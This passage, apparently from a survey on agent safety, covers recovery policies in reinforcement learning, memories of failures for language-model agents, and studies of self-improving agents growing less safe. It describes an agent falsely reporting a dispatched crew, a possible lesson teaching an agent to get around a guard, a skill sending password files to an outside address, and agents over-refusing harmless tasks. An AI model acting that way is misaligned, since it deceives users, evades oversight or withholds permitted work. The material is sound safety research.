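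An agent that rejects a risky action still needs another action to take. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna et al., 2020) trains a separate recovery policy for this, whose only goal is to reduce risk. The task policy is trained to maximize reward without considering safety, and the recovery policy takes over when the task policy proposes an action that is too risky. This way, one network doesn't have to learn two conflicting goals.

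The agent begins with a record of failures, which people can stage under controlled conditions. In the navigation tasks, the experimenters started the agent in different places and steered it into the nearest obstacle. In a task with stacked blocks, they used 20,000 recorded steps, but 1,000 were enough for good performance. The method did much worse without training on this record beforehand.

The task policy also has to learn that some of its proposals trigger a recovery. If it proposes "forward" and the recovery policy moves the robot back instead, the agent records the result as the outcome of "forward". Without this relabelling, the task policy rarely succeeded, because it never learned what its proposals led to.

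Thananjeyan and colleagues measured results with a ratio:

(successes + 1) / (failures + 1)

In *Recovery RL*, the ratio of successes to failures was 2 to 20 times higher than for the next best method in six simulated tasks, and 3 times higher on a surgical research robot that had to avoid obstacles. An earlier preprint gives higher figures, 2 to 80 times in simulation and 12 times on the robot, but it used three runs per simulated task instead of ten, and a different physical task. The lower figures are the ones to use, though with some care, because the ratio is very sensitive when failures are rare. One is added to each count, so an agent with 100 successes and no failures scores 101, and a single failure halves that.

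In most tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when a failure happened, which means the critic had detected the danger but the agent couldn't escape it. Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues later saw the same pattern with their cart and drone. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest using the warning to call a person instead when recovery is hard to learn.

An agent can also reuse actions that helped it escape similar danger before. In *Improving Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning using Unsupervised Action Planning* (Hsu, Huang and Ha, 2021), the agent stores every action that took it from danger back to safety and groups these actions by how similar the situations were. When it is in danger again, it searches the matching group and takes the stored action that earned the most reward, unless its own choice is already in the group.

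The designers supply a danger score between 0 and 1, based for example on the distance to the nearest obstacle or the tilt of a block, and a score of 0.5 or more counts as dangerous. The method therefore does not learn to recognise danger itself. The first time the agent meets a danger, it may have no suitable action to retrieve.

Hsu and colleagues compared methods on six simulated tasks and found that no single use of past failures was best on all of them. They measured total failures during training, with the worst method on each task set to 1. Adding the store to PPO-Lagrangian, an algorithm that adjusts its safety penalty as it learns, cut failures from 0.70 to 0.29 on a task where the agent had to reach a goal past fixed hazards, and from 0.29 to 0.04 where a robot arm had to push a block without toppling it. Failures stayed at 0.41 where a robot hand had to turn a pen. Intrinsic fear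 did better than any version of their method on the two tasks with fixed hazards, scoring 0.14 and 0.10, but with moving obstacles it scored 0.70, against 0.12 or less for the versions with a store.

### Fine-tuning real robots

Most robot developers now train a policy on demonstrations first and then improve it by reinforcement learning, which still requires exploration. In *Failure-Aware RL*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) tried to make this second stage safer on a real robot arm by reducing failures that require a person to intervene, such as a broken glass or an object knocked out of reach.

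Before the robot starts exploring, it learns a task policy from demonstrations of the task and a recovery policy from demonstrations of getting out of trouble. It also learns a world model from the task demonstrations and recorded failures, which predicts what will happen over the next few steps if the task policy carries on. If the predicted risk is above the limit, the recovery policy acts.

They first tested the method in simulation, where it reduced failed attempts by an average of 43.6% compared with ordinary fine-tuning. They also replaced parts of it to see which mattered. The table shows the average number of failed attempts during a million steps.

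| Task | Full method | Critic from *Recovery RL* instead of a world model | Planning instead of a recovery policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push a puck without leaving the workspace | 951 | 1,251 | 1,112 |
| Hit a ball without leaving the pitch | 879 | 1,687 | 2,023 |
| Push a fragile object around a wall | 3,393 | 4,234 | 3,753 |
| Push an object past a vase | 1,915 | 2,175 | 2,229 |

Looking ahead with a world model helped most with the rolling ball, where the simpler critic allowed 92% more failures. In the vase task, results varied more between runs than between methods. Even the full method failed hundreds or thousands of times in every task, so it would be too dangerous for anything fragile without more protection.

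On the real arm, Li and colleagues compared 50 training attempts with and without protection on three tasks. The protected robot spent 73.1% fewer steps in failure. They also report that its performance rose by an average of 11.3% over its own starting level. By the same calculation, the unprotected robot improved by 15.0%, but it started lower, and the protected robot finished ahead on two of the three tasks. The results show a large gain in safety but no clear evidence that the protected robot learned faster.

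For the real-robot data, a person steered the arm by remote control into failures that the robot was likely to have. For the recovery demonstrations, Li and colleagues had the operator notice when the robot was approaching a failure and show it how to get out. All three sets took only 30 to 60 minutes per task. In simulation, the failures came from the agent's own policy with random noise added, so they resembled the mistakes it would make when exploring.

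The world model and recovery policy stay fixed during fine-tuning. This protects them from the forgetting that Lipton and colleagues described, but it also stops them from learning from new kinds of accidents. As the task policy improves, it may reach situations that nobody recorded. The theoretical argument for better performance also assumes that safe actions earn more reward than risky ones. This assumption fails wherever a dangerous shortcut earns more, as on the bridge between the lava pits.

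Older safety algorithms did badly when Li and colleagues used them to fine-tune the same policies. In the puck task, PPO-Lagrangian ended with an average return of 421, compared with 4,594 for the new method. Methods designed to train an agent from scratch can apparently destroy the skills of an agent that is already trained.

Other recent work on robots also makes more use of failures. *Failing Forward* (2026) points out that developers typically discard failures when they train vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and written instructions into movements. It adds failures followed by corrections to the training data, so that the robot learns to recover when something goes wrong. *Robot Critics that Sweat the Small Stuff* (2026) tested critics, which are models that judge whether a robot is making progress. Training them only on successful runs reduced their accuracy at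 telling success from failure by 26%. The paper notes that failures specific to one policy can look very different from other failures, which is a reason to collect them from the robot that will use the critic.

Like *Recovery RL*, *Recova* (2026) has separate task and recovery policies, but its recovery policy puts the scene right so that the task can continue, rather than trying to prevent the failure. A language-model agent watches the robot's progress, calls for a recovery when one is needed, checks that the robot can work again and resumes the task. The agent develops both policies in a digital copy of the robot's surroundings, because practising recoveries on real hardware risks damage and needs frequent resets. Both policies then improve with experience on the real robot, including human demonstrations of how to recover.

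### When an agent learns too much caution

An agent that avoids an action collects no more data about it, so it can't find out that it has overestimated the danger. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the hot stove effect. The name comes from Mark Twain's remark that a cat that sits on a hot stove lid will never sit on any stove lid again, even a cold one.

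Suppose an action goes wrong 10% of the time and is still the best one available. If the agent gives it up after one bad outcome, the chance that it will do so within ten tries is:

1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 0.65

An agent that has been lucky with an action and thinks it is safer than it is will keep using it and eventually learn the truth, but an agent that has been unlucky stops using the action and so doesn't find out that it overestimated the danger. Denrell and March showed that this makes learners avoid risky and unfamiliar options even if they have no built-in dislike of risk.

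Srinivasan and colleagues saw excess caution in a task where a robot hand had to turn a cube. An agent with a safety critic dropped the cube less often than one without, but it was also worse at turning the cube. They don't show that the hot stove effect caused this, and a critic carried over from an easier task could be too cautious for other reasons. Language models can also be too cautious and refuse harmless tasks because they resemble harmful ones, which is called over-refusal.

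One remedy is to wait for more evidence. The table compares rules that drop an action after one, two or three failures.

| Failures before the agent drops the action | Chance of dropping an action that fails 10% of the time, within ten tries | Average tries before dropping one that fails half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 2 |
| 2 | 26% | 4 |
| 3 | 7% | 6 |

Waiting for three failures instead of one lets every bad action fail two more times, which makes sense for spilled buckets but not for electrical fires. A fixed count also only delays the block, since an action that fails 10% of the time will almost certainly fail three times in 100 tries. A safety critic does better by estimating the failure rate and comparing it with a limit. But if the same action failed twice in its first four tries, the estimated rate would be 50%, and once the critic blocked the action, the agent would get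 no more data to correct that estimate.

The agent therefore has to retry some actions deliberately. Denrell and March found that learners reject fewer good options if they adapt more slowly or less precisely, but they also persist longer with bad ones. SQRL is more selective. During pre-training, it chooses actions whose estimated risk is just below the limit, where a small error in the critic would change the decision. Once failures are no longer acceptable, the agent can retry actions in a simulator.

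A safety critic that learns from everything the agent has done can raise false alarms, because a careful action early in training may look dangerous if a reckless one followed it. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore train the critic on attempts in which it was already filtering the agent's actions. Pham and colleagues avoid another source of false alarms by labelling actions as good, bad or uncertain, and they label an action bad only if it makes failure inevitable. A separate learning process tries to settle the uncertain cases.

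A more precise lesson can also leave the agent more freedom. *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (2026) describes a robot that swung the rear of its base into a cabinet while turning on the spot. From then on, the agent checked the area each base movement would sweep through, rather than avoiding turns or cabinets altogether. The same robot overloaded its wrist when it lifted a bucket while squatting. The operator had it stand up before lifting, and the agent kept that as a rule, so it could still lift buckets.

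## Giving a language-model agent a memory of its mistakes

The robot that learned to stand up before lifting a bucket stored the lesson as a written rule. Written lessons also suit language-model agents, because they take effect on the next task without retraining, and people can read, correct or delete them.

Shinn, Cassano and colleagues (2023) introduced this method in *Reflexion*. Their agent attempts a task and finds out only whether it succeeded or what score it got. It then writes a short account of what went wrong and reads it before trying again. Compared with strong baselines, *Reflexion* raised success by 22 percentage points on ALFWorld's household tasks over 12 rounds, by 20% on HotPotQA's reasoning questions, and by up to 11% on Python programming problems.

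In those tests the agent could retry a task it had failed, but an agent that has deleted a user's photos can't, so a safety lesson has to help with later, different tasks.

### From a failed attempt to a stored lesson

The usual procedure has five steps:

1. A user, a tester or a verifier (a program or model that checks the finished attempt) labels the attempt as a failure.
2. A language model reads the record of the attempt and writes a lesson.
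3. The system stores the lesson with a description of when it applies.
4. When the agent faces a new task, the system retrieves lessons from similar situations. It usually measures similarity by converting each text into a list of numbers and comparing the lists.
5. The agent receives the lesson as advice, or a separate guard uses it to block an action.

A lesson stored in the agent's memory has to address the decision that caused the failure. In *Trajectory-Informed Memory Generation for Self-Improving Agent Systems*, Fang, Isahagian and colleagues (2026) also want the lesson to specify a check. A shopping agent can do little with "Make sure payment works", but it can follow an instruction to look up the saved payment methods before checkout and confirm that there is at least one. On new tasks in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, their system raised the share of scenarios an agent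 completed by up to 14.3 percentage points.

A guard, like the rules that Ma and colleagues learned from labelled runs, doesn't depend on the agent following advice.

### One failure, three possible lessons

An example in *SafeCoEvo* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) shows why the scope of a lesson matters. A user told an agent about power cuts in the northern sector of a city and asked it to deal with them. The software listed three grids (Sector 1, Sector 2 and Sector 3), and the agent noted it couldn't tell which was in the north. It chose Sector 1 anyway because of its frequent outages, ordered a maintenance crew there and restored the power. When it checked afterwards, the software showed that no crew had gone out, but the agent told the user it had sent one.

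Here are three lessons a system might write about the choice of sector:

- Too narrow: "Do not send maintenance to Sector 1 when a user reports outages in the northern sector."
- Too broad: "Do not use the power-grid tools."
- Well written: "Do not change critical infrastructure while it is unclear which part the user means. Look for more information, ask the user, or propose a plan without carrying it out."

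The well-written version is close to the one SafeCoEvo stored. The table shows what a guard would do if it applied each lesson literally. The guard should stop the first three requests until the user clarifies them, and allow the last two.

| New request | Narrow lesson | Broad lesson | Well-written lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the outages in the northern sector | Blocks the crew for Sector 1, but not restoring power there | Blocks | Blocks |
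| Restore power in the "eastern district", which matches no grid on the list | Allows | Blocks | Blocks |
| Close "the valve by the hospital" at a waterworks with three such valves | Allows | Allows | Blocks |
| Restore power to Sector 2, which the user has named | Allows | Blocks | Allows |
| List the faults on every grid | Allows | Blocks | Allows |

The broad lesson is about power grids, but the mistake was to act on an unclear request. The lesson therefore stops harmless work and misses the danger at the waterworks. SafeCoEvo also stored a second lesson, about the false report: if a check contradicts what the agent is about to tell the user, the agent should report what the check found.

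Lessons are more likely to have the right scope if each one must include its exceptions. In *SHE* (2026), each record pairs a harmful boundary with a benign one and keeps examples of blocked and allowed cases, the trajectories behind them and a confidence level. For the power cuts, restoring power to a guessed sector would go on the harmful side, and restoring it to a sector the user had named would go on the benign side. *Membrane* (2026) also stores both the conditions that make a request safe and those that make it unsafe. After a decision, it can add a record, refine an old one, delete one that led the guard to a wrong decision, or change nothing.

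### Blocking a robot's next mistake

In *Learning Safe Robot Planning from Unsafe Experiences*, Zhao, Du and An (2026) built a memory for robots that take their commands from a language model. After a violation, the system stores the command, the scene, the harm and the time. One entry records that pushing a vase broke it. When similar entries build up, the system turns them into a general rule with a confidence level, such as blocking any push of a fragile object (0.92). Over 200 interactions, it condensed 78 entries into 12 rules.

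Before the robot acts, the system compares the new command and scene with its memory. When the language model proposed pushing a glass vase, the system found a match with a score of 0.91, blocked the command and prompted the model for another. The model then proposed driving around the vase.

The test used 50 scenarios with a Jackal, a small wheeled robot, and a memory that began with ten violations.

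| Protection | Safety rate | Task success | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 98% | 0% |
| Fixed rules | 78% | 89% | 11% |
| Memory of violations | 94% | 97% | 3% |

The rise from 78% to 94% amounts to eight more safe scenarios out of 50, and Zhao and colleagues describe their experiments as preliminary. How well the result carries over depends on how closely a robot's later work resembles the stored violations. The rule about fragile objects could also be too broad for other settings, such as a restaurant where a robot may have to push a trolley full of glasses.

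### Why a wrong safety lesson is worse than a wrong tip

A shopping agent that retrieves the wrong tip may buy the wrong shirt, but *LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) points out that a single wrongly retrieved lesson in a safety memory can leak private information or lead a guard to approve a dangerous action.

This can happen because safety memories also contain lessons that permit actions. A list of forbidden actions can only make an agent more cautious, but a system that also corrects over-refusal has to store cases where the guard should have allowed an action. For example, LiSA learned that people in confidential jobs may share general information such as event schedules. If a clinic's agent were about to email a patient's appointments to a stranger, the guard could retrieve this lesson, wrongly treat the appointments as that kind of schedule, and let the patient's details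 leak.

LiSA therefore limits when its guard can use a lesson. The guard is a small language model that allows or refuses each action, and its weights never change. At the end of each day, a stronger model turns the mistakes users reported into at most three general policies. When similar cases had different correct answers, LiSA adds local rules that specify the difference. For example, coworkers may share details for routine coordination, but they may not share a client's insurance information with someone who has no clear need for it.

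Each general policy has a count s of the cases that support it and a count c of those that contradict it. LiSA calculates:

confidence = 5th percentile of Beta(1 + s, 1 + c)

The beta distribution represents how plausible each possible accuracy is, given the counts. Taking the 5th percentile gives an accuracy that the policy exceeds with 95% probability. If nothing contradicts the policy, the formula becomes:

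confidence = 0.05^(1/(s + 1))

A policy's confidence is 0.22 with one supporting case, 0.549 with four and 0.61 with five. Plain accuracy would give a perfect score to a policy that had been right in its only case. The guard receives a policy only if its confidence is at least 0.55, so the policy needs five supporting cases, or about seven if one case contradicts it. This threshold doesn't apply to local rules, which the guard receives with their counts.

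Kim and colleagues simulated five to ten days of use, with 50 or 60 decisions a day, on two sets of privacy cases and one set of harmful requests to agents. They also reversed some of the users' corrections to see how much wrong corrections would matter. The scores are macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for allowing and refusing.

| What the guard could consult | All reports correct | 10% wrong | 20% wrong |
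|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.818 | 0.818 | 0.818 |
| Similar past cases | 0.891 | 0.878 | 0.863 |
| General lessons with no confidence limit | 0.936 | 0.882 | 0.857 |
| LiSA | 0.962 | 0.933 | 0.917 |

General lessons worked better than past cases when the reports were correct, but their performance dropped more when reports were wrong, because one wrong report can affect many later decisions. With correct reports, the local rules contributed most, and removing them lowered the score to 0.931. With 20% of reports wrong, the confidence limit mattered more. Removing it lowered the score to 0.854, and replacing it with plain accuracy gave 0.883.

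The limit is weaker than it looks, because LiSA's starting counts for a policy include the reports it used to write that policy. If five mistakes on one day all had "allow" as the correct answer, a new policy that recommends allowing can pass before anyone has tried it on a new case.

The simulation also reported every mistake the guard made. Real users notice at once when a guard refuses a harmless request, but they may never learn of a leak, so their reports would produce too many permissive lessons. LiSA lets developers set a higher limit for permissive lessons than for those that refuse, which would help, but the experiments used 0.55 for both.

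### Updating the instructions and the guard together

SafeCoEvo, the system behind the power-grid example, stores lessons as text and also trains a guard on them. The model that does the tasks never changes. After each task, another language model reads the record and the feedback, and may edit the agent's safety instructions, memory, skills, permission lessons and rules for using the guard. The edits take effect from the next task.

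A growing collection of notes becomes repetitive and contradictory, so SafeCoEvo also retrains the guard at longer intervals. For each of the guard's past decisions, the training data contains the situation, the proposed action, the guard's verdict and whether the action was actually unsafe. Training penalizes the guard more for approving an unsafe action than for blocking a safe one, but it penalizes both, so the guard can't do well by blocking everything.

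The model that writes the lessons has instructions never to teach the agent how to get around the guard. Without those instructions, if a task failed because the guard blocked an action, the model could write a lesson telling the agent to try another tool next time.

Cheng and colleagues tested the system on 1,024 tasks in a fixed order, some with ordinary hazards and others with attacks meant to divert the agent. Unsafe outcomes occurred in 74.7% of tasks without protection, 24.1% with *SHE* and 14.0% with SafeCoEvo. Task success was 63.9% with *SHE* and 76.1% with SafeCoEvo. Updating only the text gave 18.0% unsafe outcomes and 75.2% task success, so most of the improvement came from the written lessons.

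They then froze the system and tried it on 300 new tasks. Each entry gives the share of unsafe outcomes, then the share of tasks completed.

| Version of SafeCoEvo | 100 tasks with ordinary hazards | 200 tasks with attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Before any learning | 17% / 73% | 20% / 2% |
| Updated text only | 23% / 67% | 0% / 86.5% |
| Updated text, guard trained on the first 512 tasks | 23% / 68% | 0% / 88% |
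| Updated text, guard trained on all 1,024 tasks | 17% / 72% | 0% / 85% |

The lessons worked extremely well against attacks, even in settings the agent had not seen. They didn't help with ordinary hazards, where the version with the most guard training only matched the system's initial performance. Attacks may resemble one another more than accidents do, which would make lessons about attacks easier to reuse. The benchmark's evaluator also judged every task and could explain its verdict to the model writing the lessons. A deployed agent would have to rely on a verifier or on users, who make more mistakes.

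### When a wrong lesson comes back

An agent can relearn a wrong lesson after someone deletes it. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) call this error reproduction in *More Memory, Worse Agents*. Suppose a coding agent has a note to delete a shared cache before every build. It follows the note, and the build succeeds for an unrelated reason. If a developer later deletes the note, the record of that run still shows a cache deletion followed by a successful build, so the system may write the same lesson again.

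Wang and colleagues compared four kinds of memory in simulations of household tasks, online shopping and science experiments, using three models. In each of ten rounds, the agent practised, updated its memory and then took a test on other tasks. The table shows average success after the last round.

| What the agent stored | Success on new tasks |
|---|---|
| Records of past attempts | 53.5% |
| Written lessons | 49.0% |
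| Both | 49.3% |
| Records, with guidance written for each task and then discarded | 59.9% |

An agent without memory averaged about 41%, so stored lessons helped, but less than the records they came from. The best design, which Wang and colleagues call Anti-Persistence, retrieves records of similar attempts and either uses them directly or writes guidance from them, depending on what worked on similar tasks. When the experimenters made it store its guidance instead of discarding it, its success rate fell in all four settings they tried, by 3.3 to 28 percentage points.

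This shows that storing guidance did harm, but not that bad lessons led to more bad lessons, because an agent that kept rereading the same bad lesson would also do worse. A more direct audit flagged lessons associated with lower success, then checked the lessons the system wrote from runs in which the agent had seen a flagged one. In most of six settings, these later lessons were more likely to be flagged themselves, by up to 55 percentage points. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the cause could be something else, such as a lesson that comes up mainly in difficult tasks.

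A wrong lesson may do little harm at first. With no written skills, an agent completed 23% of 30 AppWorld tasks. It completed 40% with useful skills, or about five more tasks, and 20% with deliberately wrong ones, or about one fewer.

These experiments measured task success. In a safety memory, a lesson that wrongly forbids an action could be harder to correct, because the hot stove effect keeps the agent from testing it. Discarding guidance also has a safety drawback, because the agent gets no warning if the system fails to retrieve the record of a catastrophe. For known catastrophes, developers would still need a permanent block, such as the table Shperberg and colleagues used.

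### Checking a lesson against the run it came from

Another remedy is to keep the lesson but let the agent check it. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, looked at 355 failures on tasks that an agent had solved three times out of three without memory. A language model judged that in 52% of them the agent had gone wrong by following something in its memory. It assigned these 184 failures to four causes:

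- The lesson was wrong (70 failures).
- The agent misused a valid lesson (45).
- The agent applied a valid lesson where it didn't belong (41).
- The memory held a better lesson that the agent overlooked (28).

In one household simulation, an agent had a stored rule that a task involving a lamp was finished once the object was beside the lit lamp. The agent followed the rule and failed. The rule came from an earlier run that contradicted it, but the agent had no access to that run.

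Lee and colleagues' system, WikiTrace, links each lesson to a summary of why the original run succeeded or failed, and to the full record of that run. The agent starts with all the lessons and is told to open the source when a lesson lacks a necessary detail, conflicts with another lesson or comes from a failed run, or when an action fails. In runs where it opened a source, doing so changed its plan 43% of the time.

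On eight sets of tasks, the average score was 79.5 without memory, 87.0 with the lessons alone and 90.2 with WikiTrace. Lee and colleagues also measured how often the agent failed tasks that it usually solved without memory. This happened in 6.5% of cases with the lessons alone and 4.5% with WikiTrace. When the tasks were repeated without memory, the rate was 9.7%, because agents behave differently from run to run. So memory caused some failures, but on average it made the agent more reliable. WikiTrace cost 17% more per task than the lessons alone.

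On two of the benchmarks, lessons from failed runs helped more than lessons from successful ones, and using both worked best. But lessons from failures were riskier. When the agent had only lessons from failures and couldn't open their sources, it failed 9.3% and 9.4% of the tasks it usually solved. Links to the sources reduced these rates to 7.1% and 8.9%. One reason for the risk is that the system is told only that a run failed and has to guess which action caused the failure.

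WikiTrace built its memory once, from runs without memory, so the experiment doesn't show whether links would stop errors from being repeated over many rounds. It also measured task performance, not harm. Still, opening an old record is a small burden compared with an irreversible mistake, so a safety memory could require the agent to open one before any action it can't undo.

A lesson's source can show that it was wrong from the start, but not that it has since become out of date. *SafeCommit* (2026) gives the example of an agent allowed to delete files in a workspace, whose memory points to a folder that other people have since begun to share. *MemoGuard* (2026) describes the same problem in robots, where a remembered route matches the present situation but the layout has changed or the battery is too low. SafeCommit has the agent consider every plausible state of affairs, including that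 a record is out of date or a permission has lapsed, and check whether the action would be unsafe in any of them. Checking individual records may still not be enough, because harmless memories can make an agent less safe as they build up, as Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues found in *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026).

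## How experience of success can make an agent less safe

Most agents with a memory record both what worked and what failed. Suppose a coding agent skips a confirmation step, finishes sooner, and nothing goes wrong. If the system judges attempts only by whether the agent finished the task, it records the shortcut as a good method, and the agent may use it again when the confirmation matters.

Harmless memories can also make an agent less safe. An agent that has had only harmless tasks has never needed to decline one, so everything in its memory is about getting things done. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a simulated home, where the agent had to light a candle and put it in a cabinet. Its memory supplied three sensible lessons from earlier chores: activate the key components, locate objects before moving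 them, and break a task into steps. The agent used these lessons to plan the task, even though a burning candle in a cabinet is a fire hazard.

### Safety loss after harmless tasks

Zhao and colleagues measured this effect in seven models. Each agent built a memory from 812 harmless tasks on simulated websites or 269 harmless household tasks, while the model's weights stayed the same. It then took safety tests with the three most relevant memories added to its instructions. The table shows how often each agent acted unsafely with and without the memory.

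| Model | Harmful browser tasks (BrowserART) | Risky web tasks (Agent-SafetyBench) | Hazardous household tasks (SafeAgentBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.0% → 50.0% | 56.9% → 63.6% | 21.2% → 29.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.0% → 23.0% | 34.6% → 37.7% | 30.1% → 39.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48.0% → 61.0% | 39.7% → 42.5% | 24.5% → 36.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39.0% → 53.0% | 45.9% → 51.1% | 25.3% → 28.6% |
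| Qwen3-32B | 62.0% → 76.0% | 51.8% → 54.2% | 20.1% → 27.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 62.0% → 73.0% | 56.2% → 58.1% | 20.4% → 29.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.0% → 77.0% | 56.6% → 58.4% | 15.6% → 21.2% |

The rate of unsafe behaviour rose in all 21 comparisons, which is unlikely to be chance, though some of the increases were small. Claude's increase on the browser tasks, for example, was six tasks out of 100. With a second kind of memory, which kept growing as the agent worked, unsafe behaviour rose early and never returned to its starting level.

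Longer instructions can themselves change a model's behaviour, so the experimenters also replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length. GPT-4o acted unsafely on 37% of browser tasks without memory, 51% with the growing memory and 38% with the extra instructions. The content of the memories therefore caused most of the increase.

However, a loss of caution explains only part of the increase. Annotators examined cases where the memory had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. In 18% to 39% of the household cases, depending on the model, the memory mainly corrected the format of the agent's plan, so the agent had seemed safe before only because its plan didn't work.

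### Adding memories of refusal

An agent in use will also meet harmful requests. Zhao and colleagues mixed 50 harmful tasks in with the harmless ones and controlled which outcomes went into memory. Agents that remembered carrying out harmful tasks became less safe as they went on. Memories of refusing, alone or mixed with memories of carrying out harmful tasks, greatly slowed the decline, but the agents then completed fewer harmless tasks, which suggests over-refusal. In the household tests, the mixture made agents safer than memories of harmful successes alone and more useful than memories of refusals alone.

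A system could store each refusal beside a similar request that the agent should accept, as *SHE* does. The experiment did not include such pairs, so the trade-off may be partly due to how the memory recorded refusals.

### Four routes to misevolution

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) use "misevolution" to mean an agent's self-improvement going wrong in unintended and harmful ways. They examined changes to an agent's model, memory, tools and workflow (the sequence of steps and model calls the agent uses for a task).

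| Part that changed | What the agent did to improve | Safety before | Safety after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | A 7-billion-parameter model trained on coding problems it had set itself | Refused 31.3% of requests for malicious code | Refused 0.6% |
| Model | A computer-using agent trained on tasks chosen to address its failures | Unsafe outcome in 39.5% of tests | Unsafe outcome in 55.3% |
| Memory | A coding agent with a 480-billion-parameter model stored strategies from three rounds of software tasks | Refused 99.4% of requests for malicious code | Refused 54.4% |
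| Tools | Agents using eight different models wrote tools and reused them | Not measured | Unsafe in 65.5% of cases |
| Workflow | A search program looked for the workflow that solved the most coding problems | Refused 36.3% of requests for malicious code | Refused 5.6% |

The optimised workflow, which looked harmless, generated three answers and tended to pick the most detailed one. Given a request for malicious code, it chose a program that contacted an attacker's server over one that only printed a message.

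The result on tools is weaker evidence of a decline in safety, because Shao and colleagues did not compare agents that reused stored tools with agents that wrote new code for each task. In nearly half of the unsafe cases, the stored tool was sound and the agent used it carelessly.

A single event can also change an agent's behaviour abruptly. In a simulation of customer service, an agent was stable for 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It began to associate refunds with high ratings, and its unsafe behaviour increased sharply. The experimenters also wrote 40 cases in which past ratings favoured an action that would harm the user or the company. Seven models chose unsafe actions in 71.8% of these cases on average, and in none of them without the memories of past ratings. The experimenters wrote these histories to mislead, so the result doesn't show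 how often an agent would acquire such a history in ordinary use.

### How an unsafe success becomes a stored skill

Some agents save a successful procedure as a skill, a file of instructions or code for later tasks. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks a coding agent for a Git hook, a script that runs automatically when a programmer uses the version-control program Git. The hook sends local settings files, which often contain passwords, to a "team" address, and the user asks the agent to save it as the standard convention. Much later, when someone asks only for the standard hooks, the agent follows its skill and sends the settings files to the outside address. Without the skill, it would have handled the same request safely.

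An agent causes harm in this way only if it writes an unsafe skill, retrieves it for a later task and follows it. Mao and colleagues tested each step with 25 sequences of tasks. In each sequence, the agent did nine harmful tasks and nine related harmless ones in alternating groups of three. They then erased everything except the agent's skills and gave it three new harmless tasks. They tried 21 combinations of agents and skill-learning methods. All 21 wrote unsafe skills, 19 retrieved them and 15 caused harm.

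When harmless tasks replaced the harmful ones, the average rate of harm in the final tasks fell from 13.1% to 1.5%, so most of the harm came from what the agents had learned on harmful tasks. Zhao and colleagues, by contrast, measured a decline in safety after harmless tasks alone.

In a smaller test of two combinations, the rate was 16.0% with no harmful tasks, 35.3% after three and 41.3% after nine. The exact figures are doubtful because the starting rate is much higher than in the harmless-only experiment. Still, the first three harmful tasks seem to have caused most of the increase.

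### Models, retrieval and labels

Some of these results may not apply to stronger models. The 7-billion-parameter coding model, for instance, refused less than a third of malicious requests even before it trained itself. But the 480-billion-parameter model refused nearly all of them without a memory and still became much less cautious once it had one.

Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026), in *SEABench*, found a similar problem in newer models. They used GPT 5.6 Luna, Grok 4.3 and Kimi K2.5 as personal assistants that could rewrite their own instructions, memory procedures or tools. The assistants learned from harmless tasks, with feedback on whether they had finished but not on whether they had acted safely. In the final safety tests, they failed 43.9% of the time, while paired agents that couldn't change themselves never failed. But these tests had been selected for showing this difference.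 Across all 3,435 candidate tests, the assistants failed 32.2% of the time and the paired agents 24.3%. This comparison is fairer, but it still comes from a search for failures and doesn't tell us the rate in ordinary use. All three models failed some of the selected tests, though the rate varied by model, with GPT 5.6 Luna failing 30.0% of the time and Kimi K2.5 60.8%.

In experiments by Zhao and colleagues, agents became less safe when they retrieved more memories, even though each memory was harmless. The software around the model also affects safety. AutoSkill, one of the methods Mao and colleagues tested, led to harm in 14.7% of final tasks with the OpenClaw agent and 29.3% with Codex, although both ran the same model, MiniMax-M2.7.

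The effect of labels is harder to isolate. The growing memory that Zhao and colleagues used stored lessons from failures as well as successes, and the agents still became less safe. But "failure" meant not finishing the task, and the memory had no label for harm. For some of the methods in *Practice Makes Unsafe*, the labels were worse than having none, because the experiment counted a completed harmful task as a success.

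| Method | What it learned from | Harm in final tasks, Claude Code | Harm in final tasks, OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvoSkill | Failures, including refusals of harmful tasks | 30.7% | 28.0% |
| SkillsVote | Successes, including completed harmful tasks | 18.7% | 2.7% |
| SkillOpt | Both, with completed harmful tasks scored as successes | 0% | 0% |
| AutoSkill | All tasks, whatever the outcome | 16.0% | 14.7% |
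| SkillClaw | All tasks, whatever the outcome | 0% | 1.3% |

EvoSkill treated a refusal as a problem to fix and, as we would expect, did the most harm with both agents. But SkillOpt also rewarded harmful completions and carried over no harm, while AutoSkill carried over a good deal of it despite ignoring outcomes. Bad labels therefore can't be the whole explanation, and how a method writes and retrieves skills must matter too.

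### Labelling safety separately from success

A system that records safety separately from success can reject a procedure that works but does harm. Developers can apply the same principle when they choose which attempts to train on.

Mao and colleagues built SafeEvolve, a safeguard that adds such a label to skills. When the agent proposes a skill, one component scores its risk and marks the unsafe passages. Another can delete or narrow those passages but can't add anything. If later tasks that use the skill end in harm, the system counts this against the skill and eventually retires it. The table shows results from 150 final tasks with OpenClaw, using AutoSkill and EvoSkill.

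| Safeguard | Tasks with harm | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.3% | 53.3% |
| SafeEvolve's controls, guided only by usefulness | 8.0% | 72.0% |
| SecureClaw, which applies security rules | 4.7% | 60.0% |
| SafeEvolve | 4.0% | 40.7% |
| SafeEvolve-UP, which tries to preserve useful steps | 5.3% | 52.0% |

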